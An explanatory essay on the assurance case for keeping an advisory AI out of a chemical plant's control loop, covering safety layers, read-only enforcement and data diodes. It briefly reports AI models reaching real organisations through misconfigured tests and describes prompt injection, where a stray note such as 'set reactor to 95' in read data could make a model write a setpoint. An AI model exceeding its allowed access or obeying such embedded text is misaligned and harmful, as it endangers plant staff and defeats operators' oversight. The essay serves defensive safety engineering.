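# The assurance case for keeping an AI system out of the control loop of an industrial plant

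## How a plant is controlled, and what an assurance case is

Many industrial plants use an advisory AI, a system that reads process data and gives plant staff information or recommendations but has no authority to act on the plant. The owner-operator, the organisation that runs the plant and is legally responsible for its safety, commonly defends this arrangement by saying that the AI cannot affect the process because it is read-only. This defence depends on a read-only boundary, the technical and organisational measures that let plant data reach the AI and stop the AI from sending anything back. Engineers set out this kind of defence as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting.

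Whether the defence succeeds depends on how a plant's equipment holds a process steady, what intervenes when it fails to do so, and how data leaves the site. The example used here to illustrate all three is a chemical reactor, which is invented, as are its figures.

### One control loop

The reactor takes in 10 tonnes of liquid feed an hour and turns it into product at 80 °C. The reaction gives off heat, which is carried away by cooling water running through a jacket around the vessel. If the cooling is insufficient, the liquid warms and the reaction speeds up, giving off heat even faster. Without intervention, the temperature can rise out of control.

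In normal running, a control loop prevents this by repeatedly measuring the process, comparing the measurement with a target and adjusting equipment to correct the difference. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, divides the loop into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In the reactor, the sensor measures 82 °C and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares it with the target, called the setpoint, which here is 80 °C, and calculates how much further to open the cooling valve, which is the actuator. More water flows, the temperature falls, and the next reading starts the cycle again. The cycle runs without anyone intervening and takes anything from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

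Operators watch the loop on the control-room screens, known as the human-machine interface, and use the same screens to change setpoints and tune controllers. Changing a setpoint is a powerful way to intervene. If an operator changes it from 80 to 85, the loop will hold the reactor five degrees hotter, with every component working correctly. The output of one loop can also determine the setpoint of the next, so a single change may affect several loops in the plant.

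### The control system and the safety system

The control system runs the plant in normal operation and keeps the process within its normal limits. Hazardous plants add a second set of equipment, the safety system (in full, the safety instrumented system), which acts only when a limit is passed and then brings the plant to a safe state. It has its own sensors, a logic solver that determines whether a reading has crossed the threshold, and final elements, such as valves, that carry out the shutdown.

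A plant has two systems because one fault should not both cause a problem and disable the protection against it. Suppose the control loop's sensor sticks at 80 °C while the real temperature climbs. The reading stays normal, so the controller leaves the cooling valve where it is. A shutdown system that relied on the same sensor would not act either. *Control systems*, a technical guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore calls for protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and for designers to account for whatever the two still share, including power supplies, cable routes and the maintenance crew.

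In practice, the separation varies. Safety systems historically had no connection to the rest of the plant, but NIST notes that some modern designs let them communicate with the control system, and that vendors sell products combining both. Separation is therefore a design choice at each site, and somebody has to check there whether an owner-operator's claim that the safety system is separate is true.

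### Protection layers and how often they fail

A protection layer is an independent safeguard that can stop a hazardous sequence. The reactor has three:

- At 90 °C an alarm sounds, and the operator cuts the feed or increases the cooling by hand.
- At 100 °C the safety system trips the reactor automatically by closing a shut-off valve in the feed line. With no fresh feed, the reaction dies down.
- If pressure builds up all the same, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the vessel. It needs no computer and no electricity.

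The alarm and the trip each have their own temperature sensor, separate from the one in the control loop.

An alarm does not cool the reactor by itself. Where a safety function needs the operator to act, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety-related system, along with the hardware that raises the alarm. The same operator also reads the AI's recommendations.

A demand is an event that requires a protection layer to act. The layer's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when it is needed. The hazard gets past the layer at a rate equal to the frequency of demands multiplied by that probability. For example, if a storage tank's level control fails and threatens an overfill once in ten years, and the automatic cut-off has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, the tank will overflow about once in a thousand years. A second layer that fails one time in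 ten reduces this to about once in ten thousand years, provided that the two layers fail independently. If both depend on the same float switch, the second layer may add almost no protection.

Because of the same multiplication, the control system matters to safety even when nobody counts it as a safeguard. Poor control produces more demands, and the protection layers have to meet every one of them. HSE says of control equipment in general that designers should have taken its failure into account where that failure can raise the demand rate.

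Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts no more than about once a year, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1. Each further level divides both limits by ten, so SIL 4 means a probability between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The grade applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, as the plant maintains it. A certificate for a purchased component is not enough to establish the grade, because a trip that has sat idle for years may have failed unnoticed, and only regular testing will reveal the failure.

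British regulators expect owner-operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP* explains that this means weighing the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it.

### Where the data goes

Operational technology (OT) covers the computers, networks and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The Purdue model, the usual map of OT, sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the version below. The last column shows where the reactor's equipment fits in the model.

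| Level | What sits there | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, cooling valve, feed valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The temperature controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's control-room screens |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Production planning, office computers, the advisory AI |

The control system occupies Levels 0 to 2. The table in the guidance does not list the safety system. By function, the safety system's sensors and valves belong at Level 0, and its logic solver belongs at Level 1 with the controllers. A drawing that places them there should also show them as a separate group, because sharing a level with the control system does not justify sharing a network with it.

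The historian stores plant data such as temperatures, flows, valve positions and alarms, often for years, and engineers and planners use it constantly. It is the most important component for the read-only argument because it lets people and software outside the control room study the process without connecting to a controller. NIST advises plants to permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer at Level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at Level 2 or below. Data bound for the offices passes through Level 3.

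### What advisory AI does in plants

Three uses of AI come up repeatedly. Anomaly detection works on live data near the process. For example, a model trained on the normal pattern of a pump's vibration alerts the operator when the readings depart from it. Predictive maintenance uses the historian's longer records to estimate when a part will need repair. Operator assistants suggest settings or answer questions. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives the example of a language model that summarises plant data when an operator asks.

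CISA places predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly on the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It warns that language models can produce plausible but false information, and concludes that they "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions for OT. Not all industrial AI is advisory. Some Level 1 controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing, and a plant that uses one for control cannot call that model read-only.

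These two documents are better evidence of where AI fits in a plant than of how many plants use it or how well it works. CISA lists established and potential applications together in one table and names no sites. Its worked business case describes a fictional organisation whose goals are 30 days' warning of generator failures, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Adelard writes mainly about what nuclear sites might do, and notes that many proposals are for design and maintenance, where people may find the output easier to verify, rather than for live operation.

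The reactor's advisory AI is of the more ambitious kind, because it advises on a process while it is running. It sits on the business network and reads the data that the historian sends there. A predictive model uses the plant's past records to estimate which cooling and feed settings would yield more product for less energy, and a language model puts the recommendation into words and answers the operator's questions. A typical recommendation might be to raise the feed from 10 to 11 tonnes an hour and lower the temperature setpoint from 80 to 78 °C. The operator reads this on a separate screen and, if they accept it, types the new values into the control system. The owner-operator claims that the AI has no connection through which it could enter them itself.

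### An assurance case in miniature

A network drawing is not enough to support such a claim. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy, with a main claim at the top, smaller supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. Each step includes an argument for why the lower items establish the one above.

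For example, the claim for the reactor's trip is that it stops the feed within five seconds of the temperature passing 100 °C. The argument divides this claim into parts: the sensor reads correctly, the logic solver sends the signal, and the shut-off valve closes in time. The evidence is a calibration record for the sensor, a test of the logic with a simulated high reading, and a timed closure of the valve.

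Then a maintenance fitter points out that a bypass pipe runs around the shut-off valve, and that crews open it when they service the valve. This is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The calibration is still good and the valve still closes in time, but feed could keep flowing into the reactor through the bypass. The argument wrongly assumed, without stating it, that all the feed goes through the valve. The owner-operator can answer the defeater by fitting a lock to the bypass and adding the claim "the bypass is shut whenever the reactor runs", supported by inspection records. Another defeater might concern only the evidence. For example, if the timed test used water and the real feed is much thicker, the test is not enough to support the claim, even though the claim may well be true.

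An assurance case applies only to the setting it was written for. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, includes the words "within its defined scope" in the top claim of every case. A case for this reactor with this feed does not carry over to a new product that reacts twice as fast.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testing alone can't replace an assurance case. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support the failure rate that commercial aircraft need, about one failure in a billion hours. Most plant equipment has to meet a far less severe target, but strong confidence in it still comes from understanding how it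 works, with testing in support.

That understanding is hard to get with machine learning, because the model's behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby judge this kind of assurance infeasible for AI at present. They recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler equipment that engineers can assure by conventional means. In its pure form, their approach does not rely on the AI being right.

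The read-only defence belongs to this family. It rests on the claim that bad advice from the AI cannot reach the valves, and does not depend on the advice being good. But Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, so that it includes the mechanism and the people who deal with it directly but omits the wider organisation. Taken literally, the read-only defence has an even narrower boundary, because it leaves out the operator who types in the AI's numbers.

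## What it means to be out of the control loop

The reactor's operator accepts the AI's recommendation and types in a feed rate of 11 tonnes an hour and a temperature setpoint of 78 °C. Within minutes the cooling valve opens further. The valve moved because of a number the AI produced, even though the AI sent nothing to the control system and the operator could have refused the recommendation.

Someone who calls this AI "read-only" could mean any of three things:

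- **No technical path.** No connection, however indirect, carries the AI's output to plant equipment. The output gets there only if a person reads it and enters it.
- **No authority to act.** A person makes every decision about the plant and is free to reject what the AI recommends.
- **No influence.** The plant runs exactly as it would without the AI.

The reactor's owner-operator can use network tests to support the claim that the AI has no path to the control system, and operating procedures to support the claim that it has no authority. The claim that it has no influence is false, because that would require everyone to ignore its advice. The owner-operator bought the AI to get more product for less energy, which can happen only if somebody changes a setting in response to that advice.

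An AI can also have either path or authority without the other. If an engineer opens a firewall port during installation and forgets to close it, the AI has a path that nobody authorised. In another plant, the AI might have no path, but if a standing instruction tells operators to enter whatever it recommends, the AI makes the decisions even though a person types every number.

An AI is out of the control loop when it has neither a technical path to the plant nor authority to act on it. The read-only boundary is the set of measures that keep both conditions true. An AI that meets this definition may still influence the process, so an owner-operator who says that the AI "cannot affect the process" is claiming more than the boundary ensures.

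### Three published classifications

Adelard sorts AI systems by how much they can do without a person. The last column applies its four levels to the reactor.

| Level | What the AI does | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives operators facts or insight and leaves the interpretation to them | Summarises last week's temperatures |
| Advice | Suggests an action, which an operator must actively accept | Recommends a setpoint of 78 °C |
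| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed limits, while an operator can step in | Moves the setpoint itself between 78 and 82 °C |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out sequences of actions across several systems | Runs the reactor and its feed supply to meet a production target |

Adelard draws its line between action and "no action", which includes both information and advice. One system can show features of several levels. The reactor's AI gives information when its language model answers a question and advice when it recommends a setting. An operator can usually verify information some other way, for instance by looking up the temperature record, but the reasons behind a recommendation are much harder to establish.

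Adelard treats even the "no action" levels as potentially harmful. An AI that only supplies information still influences the operator's decisions, so those responsible for the plant have to work out how that information could fail. It might be wrong, leave out something critical or be selected in a slanted way, and the last two failures are harder to notice.

CISA uses the simpler terms "passive" and "active" without defining either. Active systems are those "directly influencing control", and CISA urges caution with them because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For passive systems, which include the reactor's AI on any reading of the word, CISA suggests putting the AI's recommendations through the plant's existing process for reviewing changes.

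CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote this guidance with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it in December 2025 as voluntary advice that does not override any existing legal duty. All nine bodies work in security or law enforcement, and none of them regulates process safety. An owner-operator who shows that its AI is passive has given a useful description of the system but has not met any legal test.

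The classification closest to safety engineering is in ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which assigns AI a usage level according to its final effect on the system. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes six levels, from A1 to D. At A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At D, the AI is not part of a safety function and has no impact on one, because the designers have segregated it sufficiently and controlled its behaviour.

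The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology fully with existing functional safety standards, Class II only partly, and Class III not at all. Flehmig and colleagues explain that level D is attractive because existing risk-reduction measures suffice there, so a plant can use an AI that it could never certify as part of a trip.

The reactor's AI clearly meets only one of Level D's two conditions. It is not part of a safety function, because the trip has its own sensor, logic solver and valve. It is less clear that the AI has no impact on the trip. Raising the feed from 10 to 11 tonnes an hour gives the cooling jacket roughly a tenth more heat to remove and leaves less cooling in reserve. A disturbance that the control loop used to absorb may now carry the temperature to 100 °C, so the trip may have to act more often, although it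 will work as well as before.

Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI to assist operators while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes flammable. At that concentration, a conventional shutdown system stops the transfer, whatever the AI has forecast. Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D because the shutdown system is independent of it.

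Their reasoning shows that the AI cannot disable the shutdown, but not that it cannot affect how often the shutdown has to act. If a forecast wrongly reassures the operators, they may not take a step they would have taken on the sensor readings alone, and the leak then continues until the shutdown triggers. The AI and the shutdown in their design can also share the same hydrogen sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading. An engineer who assigns an AI to level D should therefore state whether "no impact" refers only to how the safety function works or also to how often it has to act.

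A usage level has to be argued for, since no standard yet confers one. ISO/IEC wrote TR 5469 for developers of safety-related systems, and it covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps to design safety functions. An AI that advises on normal running fits none of these neatly. TR 5469 is also informative, so it sets no requirements. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) present its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as the document that will set them. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft.

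### Five hard cases

The reactor's AI is easy to classify because a person reads each number and types it in. Many real designs are harder, and it helps to ask about path, authority and influence separately.

A software supplier might offer an "accept" button that writes the recommended setpoint straight into the control system, so the operator doesn't have to type it. Under Adelard's levels this is still advice, since nothing happens until the operator agrees. But the plant now has a connection that carries the AI's output to a controller, and only the software behind the button controls what gets through. If a fault makes the screen show 78 while the software writes 87, the reactor heats up even though the operator did nothing wrong. Clicking also takes less thought than typing, which increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough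 checking. This AI is not read-only, and the owner-operator should assure it as a system that can influence control. A button that only copies the number to a notepad on the AI's own screen would not create this problem.

Another AI makes no recommendations and only supplies estimates. Some quantities, such as the concentration of product inside the vessel, are hard to measure directly, so engineers estimate them from other readings and feed the estimate to a controller as if it came from a sensor. Suppose an AI estimated the reactor's temperature this way. With the setpoint at 80 °C and the true temperature at 84, an estimate of 79 would lead the controller to close the cooling valve a little, without anyone making a decision, and the reactor would get hotter still. Although this AI only supplies information, it is inside the loop because it does the loop's measuring. Adelard's information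 level does not fit it, because that level assumes an operator who weighs the information against other sources, and a controller cannot do that.

Whether an AI that raises alarms stays out of the control loop depends on where the alarms appear and whether the plant relies on them for safety. A warning on the AI's own screen needs no path into the control system, and Adelard counts this kind of highlighting as advice. A warning in the control room's main alarm list needs a connection into Level 2, which breaches the boundary even if the message is only text. The plant's safety analysis must also give the AI's alarm no safety credit, which means it must not count on the alarm to reduce risk. The reactor's 90 °C alarm has to keep its own sensor and its own place in the analysis.

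An AI alarm that meets both conditions is out of the control loop, but it still affects the people who hear it. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and add to their mental load, which can cause further mistakes. Accurate alarms carry a different risk, because after a year of correct warnings at around 86 °C, operators may stop watching the temperature themselves. When the AI then fails to warn them, they will no longer have the extra minutes that their own attention used to give them.

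Keeping an AI out of the control loop protects the plant least in the case of the maintenance forecast, even though the separation is most complete there. An AI studies the historian's records, predicts that the reactor's relief valve is in good condition, and persuades the maintenance planner to postpone its annual test by a year. The AI has no path to the plant's controls and no authority over them, and no setting on the plant changes, but the valve becomes more likely to fail when it is needed. If relief valves of this kind stick shut, unnoticed, at a rate of 1% a year, the chance that the valve has stuck is close to zero just after a test and about 1% a year later, so it averages 0.5% over the year. If the plant waits two years, the chance climbs to about 2% and averages 1%. In general, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the time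 between tests, so doubling the time between tests doubles that probability.

This AI has weakened a protection layer even though it is out of the control loop, so Adelard has good reason to class predictive maintenance as advice. CISA's fictional example of an AI that forecasts generator failures lists only one risk from a wrong forecast, which is replacing equipment too early. For a relief valve, the dangerous error is acting too late. The owner-operator should handle the postponement through management of change, the formal review that precedes any modification to a plant, and require grounds other than the forecast.

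Finally, an engineer may ask a language model to write controller code, read it through and load it. Even if the AI runs on a laptop that has never been connected to the plant network, its code now runs in every cycle of the loop. The AI is still read-only, but that doesn't reduce the risk, which lies in the code. An operator can judge a setpoint of 78 °C in seconds, whereas an error in code may stay hidden until a rare combination of readings triggers it. The plant should therefore review and test this code at least as strictly as code that a person wrote, and more strictly still if it is for the safety system.

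This case is likely to become common. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) expect the petroleum industry to use AI to write code for both control and advisory systems. The assurance company DNV carried out their study, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil. Adelard expects off-the-shelf industrial products to contain AI-written code too, so a plant's staff may load it without knowing.

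### Whether an advisory AI needs a safety argument

The maintenance forecast also shows why it matters which systems count as safety-related. Markussen and colleagues apply the term not only to trips and shutdowns but also to control and monitoring systems, and to systems that advise operators, plan work or track the condition of equipment. They include these because, for most of them, information from an AI can lead someone to make a wrong operational decision, which can lead to an accident. They add that systems once regarded as merely advisory have become more critical as people base more decisions on software that analyses large amounts of data.

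Functional safety engineers commonly use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC takes its definition from IEC 61508, the general standard in the field, which describes a safety-related system as a "designated system" that carries out the required safety functions and is intended to achieve the reliability they need. The reactor's trip fits this definition, but the advisory AI does not. This can easily lead to the view that a system without a write path needs no safety argument.

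Flehmig and colleagues come close to that view when they base their classification on the independence of the shutdown system, but they do not fully adopt it. Their design checks the data going into the AI, monitors the AI for unusual behaviour and shows operators how uncertain each forecast is. These measures would be hard to explain if the AI had no bearing on safety.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops of the ExamAI project, points out that malfunctions outside the protective mechanisms can also be critical to safety. It concludes that engineers can reasonably assess every function for safety. Adelard similarly says that even when a system has no safety role, somebody has to understand what its AI does and how it might fail before they can show that the AI's failures have no effect on safety.

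Markussen and colleagues argue that the effort spent assessing a system should be proportional to how critical it is, with the strictest requirements reserved for dedicated safety systems. Without that principle, the wide definition would be impractical. If an advisory AI is safety-related because people act on what it tells them, so is a spreadsheet or a weather forecast, and a plant could not assess all of these as strictly as a safety trip. Markussen and colleagues also note that few established standards exist for advisory or planning systems. They list keeping an AI advisory among the barriers that prevent an unsafe condition, so they agree that staying out of the control loop reduces risk, but deny that it is enough on its own.

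Much of the disagreement is about what the label "safety-related" is for. In IEC 61508, it identifies the systems that must achieve a safety integrity level, and the reactor's AI does not need one. Markussen and colleagues use it to identify the systems that somebody must think about, which certainly include the AI. An owner-operator can accept both uses, but it can't defend the claim that no safety argument is needed, because "this system cannot harm the plant, since it has no way to write to it" is already a safety argument. The premise that the AI has no way to write to the plant needs evidence, and it is not enough on its own to show that the AI cannot harm the plant.

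### The argument and its five premises

In a sound assurance case, the owner-operator's top claim should be that the AI adds no unacceptable risk to the plant. This is more modest than claiming that "the AI cannot affect the process", and it can be true even if the AI does influence the process. "Adds" means the comparison is with the same plant without the AI. What counts as "unacceptable" depends on the local regulator's test, which in Britain is that risk must be reduced as low as reasonably practicable.

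The assurance case rests on five premises. The evidence for the first includes a one-way gateway, a device that lets data out of a network and blocks traffic coming in.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing can flow back from the AI to the plant | The gateway's design, tests that try to send traffic inwards, and an inventory of every connection | A route missing from the network drawing, such as a supplier's remote-support link |
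| 2. Collecting data does not disturb the plant | Measurements of controller and network load while data collection is at its heaviest | A new data request that slows a controller or floods the network |
| 3. Plant safety does not rest on the AI | A safety analysis that gives the AI no safety credit, and a trial period without the AI | A safeguard that staff have relaxed because the AI is watching |
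| 4. Someone or something catches wrong advice before it does harm | Trials with deliberately wrong advice, and fixed limits on the settings an operator can enter | Advice that is wrong but plausible, given to an operator with no time or means to check it |
| 5. All of this stays true over time | Records of reviewed changes, and repeated tests of the other four premises | A change that nobody recognised as affecting the boundary |

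The argument depends on all five premises. For each one, there is a possible version of the reactor in which the other four hold but the top claim is false.

If network traffic can flow from the AI's computer back to the plant's controllers, an intruder who has taken over that computer could write a setpoint of 95 °C into the temperature controller. That is hot enough to sound the alarm but too cool to trigger the trip, so the reactor would stay there until the operator worked out what had happened. Carefully checking the AI's advice would not prevent this, because the intruder changes the setpoint directly.

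Collecting data can do damage even when the data only flows out of the plant. Controllers use processing time to answer requests for readings. If new software requests thousands of values a second, a small or old controller may fall behind and adjust the cooling valve late. The temperature then swings more widely and sets off the alarm more often. CISA's generator example limits the load from data collection by requiring that gathering data for the AI not take the network above 80% of its bandwidth. CISA also prefers that the plant push data out, so that the AI needs no standing access to the plant network.

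If plant safety depends on the AI, the plant is at risk whenever the AI gives no advice. Suppose the owner-operator removes one person from the night shift because the AI monitors the trends. The AI's advice is sound whenever it arrives. Then one night the server fails, the 90 °C alarm sounds, and the remaining operator is busy elsewhere. The staffing cut has removed part of a protection layer, even though no equipment has changed.

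The premise about wrong advice is needed even when the trip works independently of what the operator types, because the trip can fail and bad advice makes it act more often. Suppose that, like the storage tank's cut-off, the trip faces one demand every ten years and lets the hazard past about once in 1,000 years, leaving the relief valve aside. If bad advice adds a further demand every two years, the rate of demands rises from 0.1 to 0.6 a year. The hazard then gets past about once in 170 years, six times as often as before, even though the trip is just as reliable.

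Each of the other four premises can become false over time, so an owner-operator that proves them on the day it installs the AI has, strictly, proved them only for that day. A contractor might later install a new link, the site might start making a different product, or the supplier might retrain the model. Adelard stresses that retraining changes an AI's behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, and that test results apply only to the version tested.

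The argument needs every premise, so doubts about them accumulate. If the owner-operator is 95% confident in each of the five premises, and the doubts are independent, its confidence in all five together is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If the doubts are related, the combined figure is still at least 75%, its value when no two premises can be false at once. Confidence is rarely this easy to quantify, but the arithmetic shows why an impressive gateway can't make up for weak evidence elsewhere. Even with complete certainty about the gateway and 95% confidence in each of the other four premises, the combined figure for independent doubts rises only to about 81%.

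The step from the premises to the top claim also contains an assumption, just as the claim about the trip assumed that all the feed passed through one valve. CISA warns that gathering plant data in one place creates a risk, because attackers can use the data to plan a more precise attack. Someone who stole the reactor's history from the business network could learn how it responds to a loss of cooling and then attack through a route that doesn't involve the AI, and all five premises would still be true. The owner-operator can deal with this defeater by protecting the exported data and saying so in the case.

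### How the argument fits Adelard's three claims

Adelard identifies three kinds of claim that can justify using an AI component. The first is that the plant can tolerate the AI's failure because wrong output would not cause a hazard. The second is that the AI could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, including people, prevent it. The third is that the AI could cause a hazard, but the risk is acceptable because the AI prevents or reduces more serious hazards. A single assurance case can use different claims for different hazards.

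People who offer the read-only defence usually mean that the plant can tolerate any error the AI makes, because the AI can't reach the valves. The premises about backflow, data collection and plant safety support this claim, and for some failures they are enough. For example, if the AI's server crashes and the plant keeps running as it did before the AI was installed, the plant has tolerated the failure.

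Adelard cautions that an AI with no direct connection to a safety function may still inform or advise people who can affect safety. To tolerate wrong advice, the owner-operator would have to show that the reactor is safe at every combination of settings the AI might propose. This is conceivable for a predictive model that outputs two numbers within fixed limits, but not for a language model, which can answer an operator's question with any sentence. The owner-operator therefore has to rely on prevention and show that the operator, or a limit in the control system, will stop wrong advice, which is why the argument needs its fourth premise.

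Arguing that an AI's benefits outweigh its risk requires evidence that the AI performs well, which the read-only defence was supposed to make unnecessary. An owner-operator may be tempted to argue this way when it has little evidence that it can prevent harm from bad advice. It might admit that operators will sometimes follow such advice, but claim that the AI also spots trouble early and prevents more accidents than it causes. Even if that is true, the argument strains the premise that plant safety does not depend on the AI. A plant can use early warnings without depending on them, but once the safety case counts them against the harm from bad advice, keeping the plant's risk acceptable depends on the AI continuing to give them.

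The assurance case should also address the AI's benefit, even where the plant can tolerate any output from it. Adelard observes that if every possible output is safe, the system could be a random number generator. Showing that the AI does no harm helps establish that the risk is tolerable. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the owner-operator must also explain why the plant should use this AI rather than a conventional alternative.

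## Showing that nothing can flow back to the plant

Two of the five premises are technical: nothing can flow back from the AI to the plant, and collecting data does not disturb the plant. Engineers can test both with instruments, so they are easier to support than the premises about people. They are also easy to overrate, because a test covers only known connections.

If the reactor's data historian sends the AI's server 500 readings every second, the owner-operator has to show what stops messages from travelling the other way, and that supplying the readings does not slow the controllers.

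### Four ways to enforce read-only

The table lists four ways to enforce "read-only", from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What enforces it | A single error that defeats it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's tendency to follow instructions | A misleading sentence in the data it reads | Repeated attempts to provoke a write, which can never be conclusive |
| Account permissions | Software that checks what each account may do | An account in a group that has write access | Log in as the AI and attempt a write |
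| Filtering firewall or gateway | Rules that software applies to traffic between networks | One rule that is too broad | Send traffic inwards and record what arrives on the plant side |
| Data diode | Hardware that cannot carry a signal inwards | A second cable that goes around it | Check for any signal towards the plant, and trace the wiring |

Suppose the reactor's language model queries the historian through a software tool that can also write values, and the model's instructions forbid writing. The tool can still write, so preventing a write depends on the model following its instructions. CISA lists prompt injection, in which text inside the data acts as an instruction to the model, among the security risks specific to AI. This can happen by accident. A maintenance note that reads "set reactor to 95", copied from an old test procedure, might be enough to make the model write that value.

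Testing can't make this method good enough. If engineers try 1,000 times to trigger a write and never succeed, they can be 95% confident that the chance per attempt is below about 0.3%. An AI that makes one recommendation an hour makes 8,760 a year, so at a 0.3% failure rate it would still cause about 26 unwanted writes a year. The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker will look for different ones.

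Account permissions are enforced outside the model, so a historian that rejects writes from the AI's account will do so whatever the model produces. The usual weakness is that permissions accumulate. An engineer tracing a fault might grant administrator rights to the account for an afternoon and forget to remove them, or the AI's server might hold the password of a second, more powerful account. A useful test is therefore to attempt a harmless write from every account whose credentials are on that server. Permissions also leave the connection open, so an intruder who finds a flaw in the historian's software may be able to bypass the check.

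A firewall can block the connection before it reaches the historian. A 2007 notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation*, describes a firewall as a filter that blocks unwanted traffic and limits the amount and type of the rest. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, a request to read a stored value carries function code 3 and a request to write one carries function code 6. Both go to the same address and port, so a firewall that examines only addresses and ports cannot tell them apart. A firewall that inspects the message itself can distinguish them, provided its rules cover every code that writes.

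Permissions and firewall rules are both configuration, which people can get wrong or change. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations through misconfigured tests, which is a reason not to rely on configuration alone to show that nothing can flow back to the plant.

A data diode uses hardware rather than software to make data flow only one way. *One-Way Flow Mechanisms*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces an entry from the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls that calls for this hardware enforcement. The entry describes protecting secrets by letting data enter a classified network but not leave it. A plant installs the same kind of device in the opposite direction, so that readings can leave but commands cannot enter.

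Product names don't reliably indicate what hardware a device contains. The catalogue treats "data diode" and "unidirectional security gateway" as two names for the same mechanism, while Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025), a vendor's handbook, covers them in separate chapters. An owner-operator should ask the supplier which physical part makes inward flow impossible. If the supplier names a setting instead, the device belongs in the firewall row of the table.

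### How a diode works without a return channel

Most software can't communicate through a one-way link, because ordinary network protocols depend on replies. To open a connection under TCP, which carries most web and database traffic, the sender sends a request, the receiver replies, and the sender confirms. Without that reply, the connection never opens. An open connection also needs replies, because the receiver acknowledges data as it arrives and the sender resends whatever isn't acknowledged.

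Reading the plant's historian database ordinarily involves sending data towards the plant. To find out the reactor's temperature over the past hour, for example, the AI's server must send the historian a request.

A firewall rule that allows only connections opened from the plant side still lets acknowledgements and responses in. An intruder who controls the outside computer could put harmful data in a response to exploit a flaw in the plant software that processes it.

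A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant end and a light detector at the business end. The business end has nothing that could send light back. On each side stands a proxy, a computer that takes the place of the distant partner in an exchange. At the reactor, the data would travel as follows:

1. The plant-side proxy logs in to the historian as an ordinary client and collects the 500 readings. All the requests and acknowledgements stay on the plant side.
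2. It packs the readings into one message with a serial number, a time stamp and a checksum, and sends the message through the diode without waiting for a reply.
3. The business-side proxy uses the checksum to detect damage and the serial number to detect gaps, then adds the readings to a copy of the historian.
4. The AI queries the copy, which can reply normally because it is on the same side of the diode.

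With no return path, the plant-side proxy cannot detect a lost message. If one message in 10,000 is lost, then at one message a second the copy would have about nine gaps a day. Sending every message twice reduces this to about one gap in three years, if the losses are independent. Often they are not, because the business-side proxy loses every message that arrives while it restarts. A sensible design therefore leaves time between the two transmissions and periodically resends a longer stretch of recent history.

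If the feed stops, the copy may keep showing 80 °C for hours while the real temperature changes, and the AI would then base its advice on outdated readings. Time stamps let the AI's screen show how old the data is, and the owner-operator can require the AI to stop making recommendations once the data is more than, say, a minute old.

A diode also blocks inward traffic that the plant needs, such as software updates, new production recipes and a supplier's remote repairs. Staff have to bring these in another way, and if the owner-operator has not planned one, they are likely to devise their own.

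### Published designs for getting data out

Recommendation NE 175 from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation technology in the process industries, sets out NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), a design for getting data out of plants. According to NAMUR, NOA sends data through a second communication channel alongside the existing automation system without affecting it, and an owner-operator can add the channel to an existing plant.

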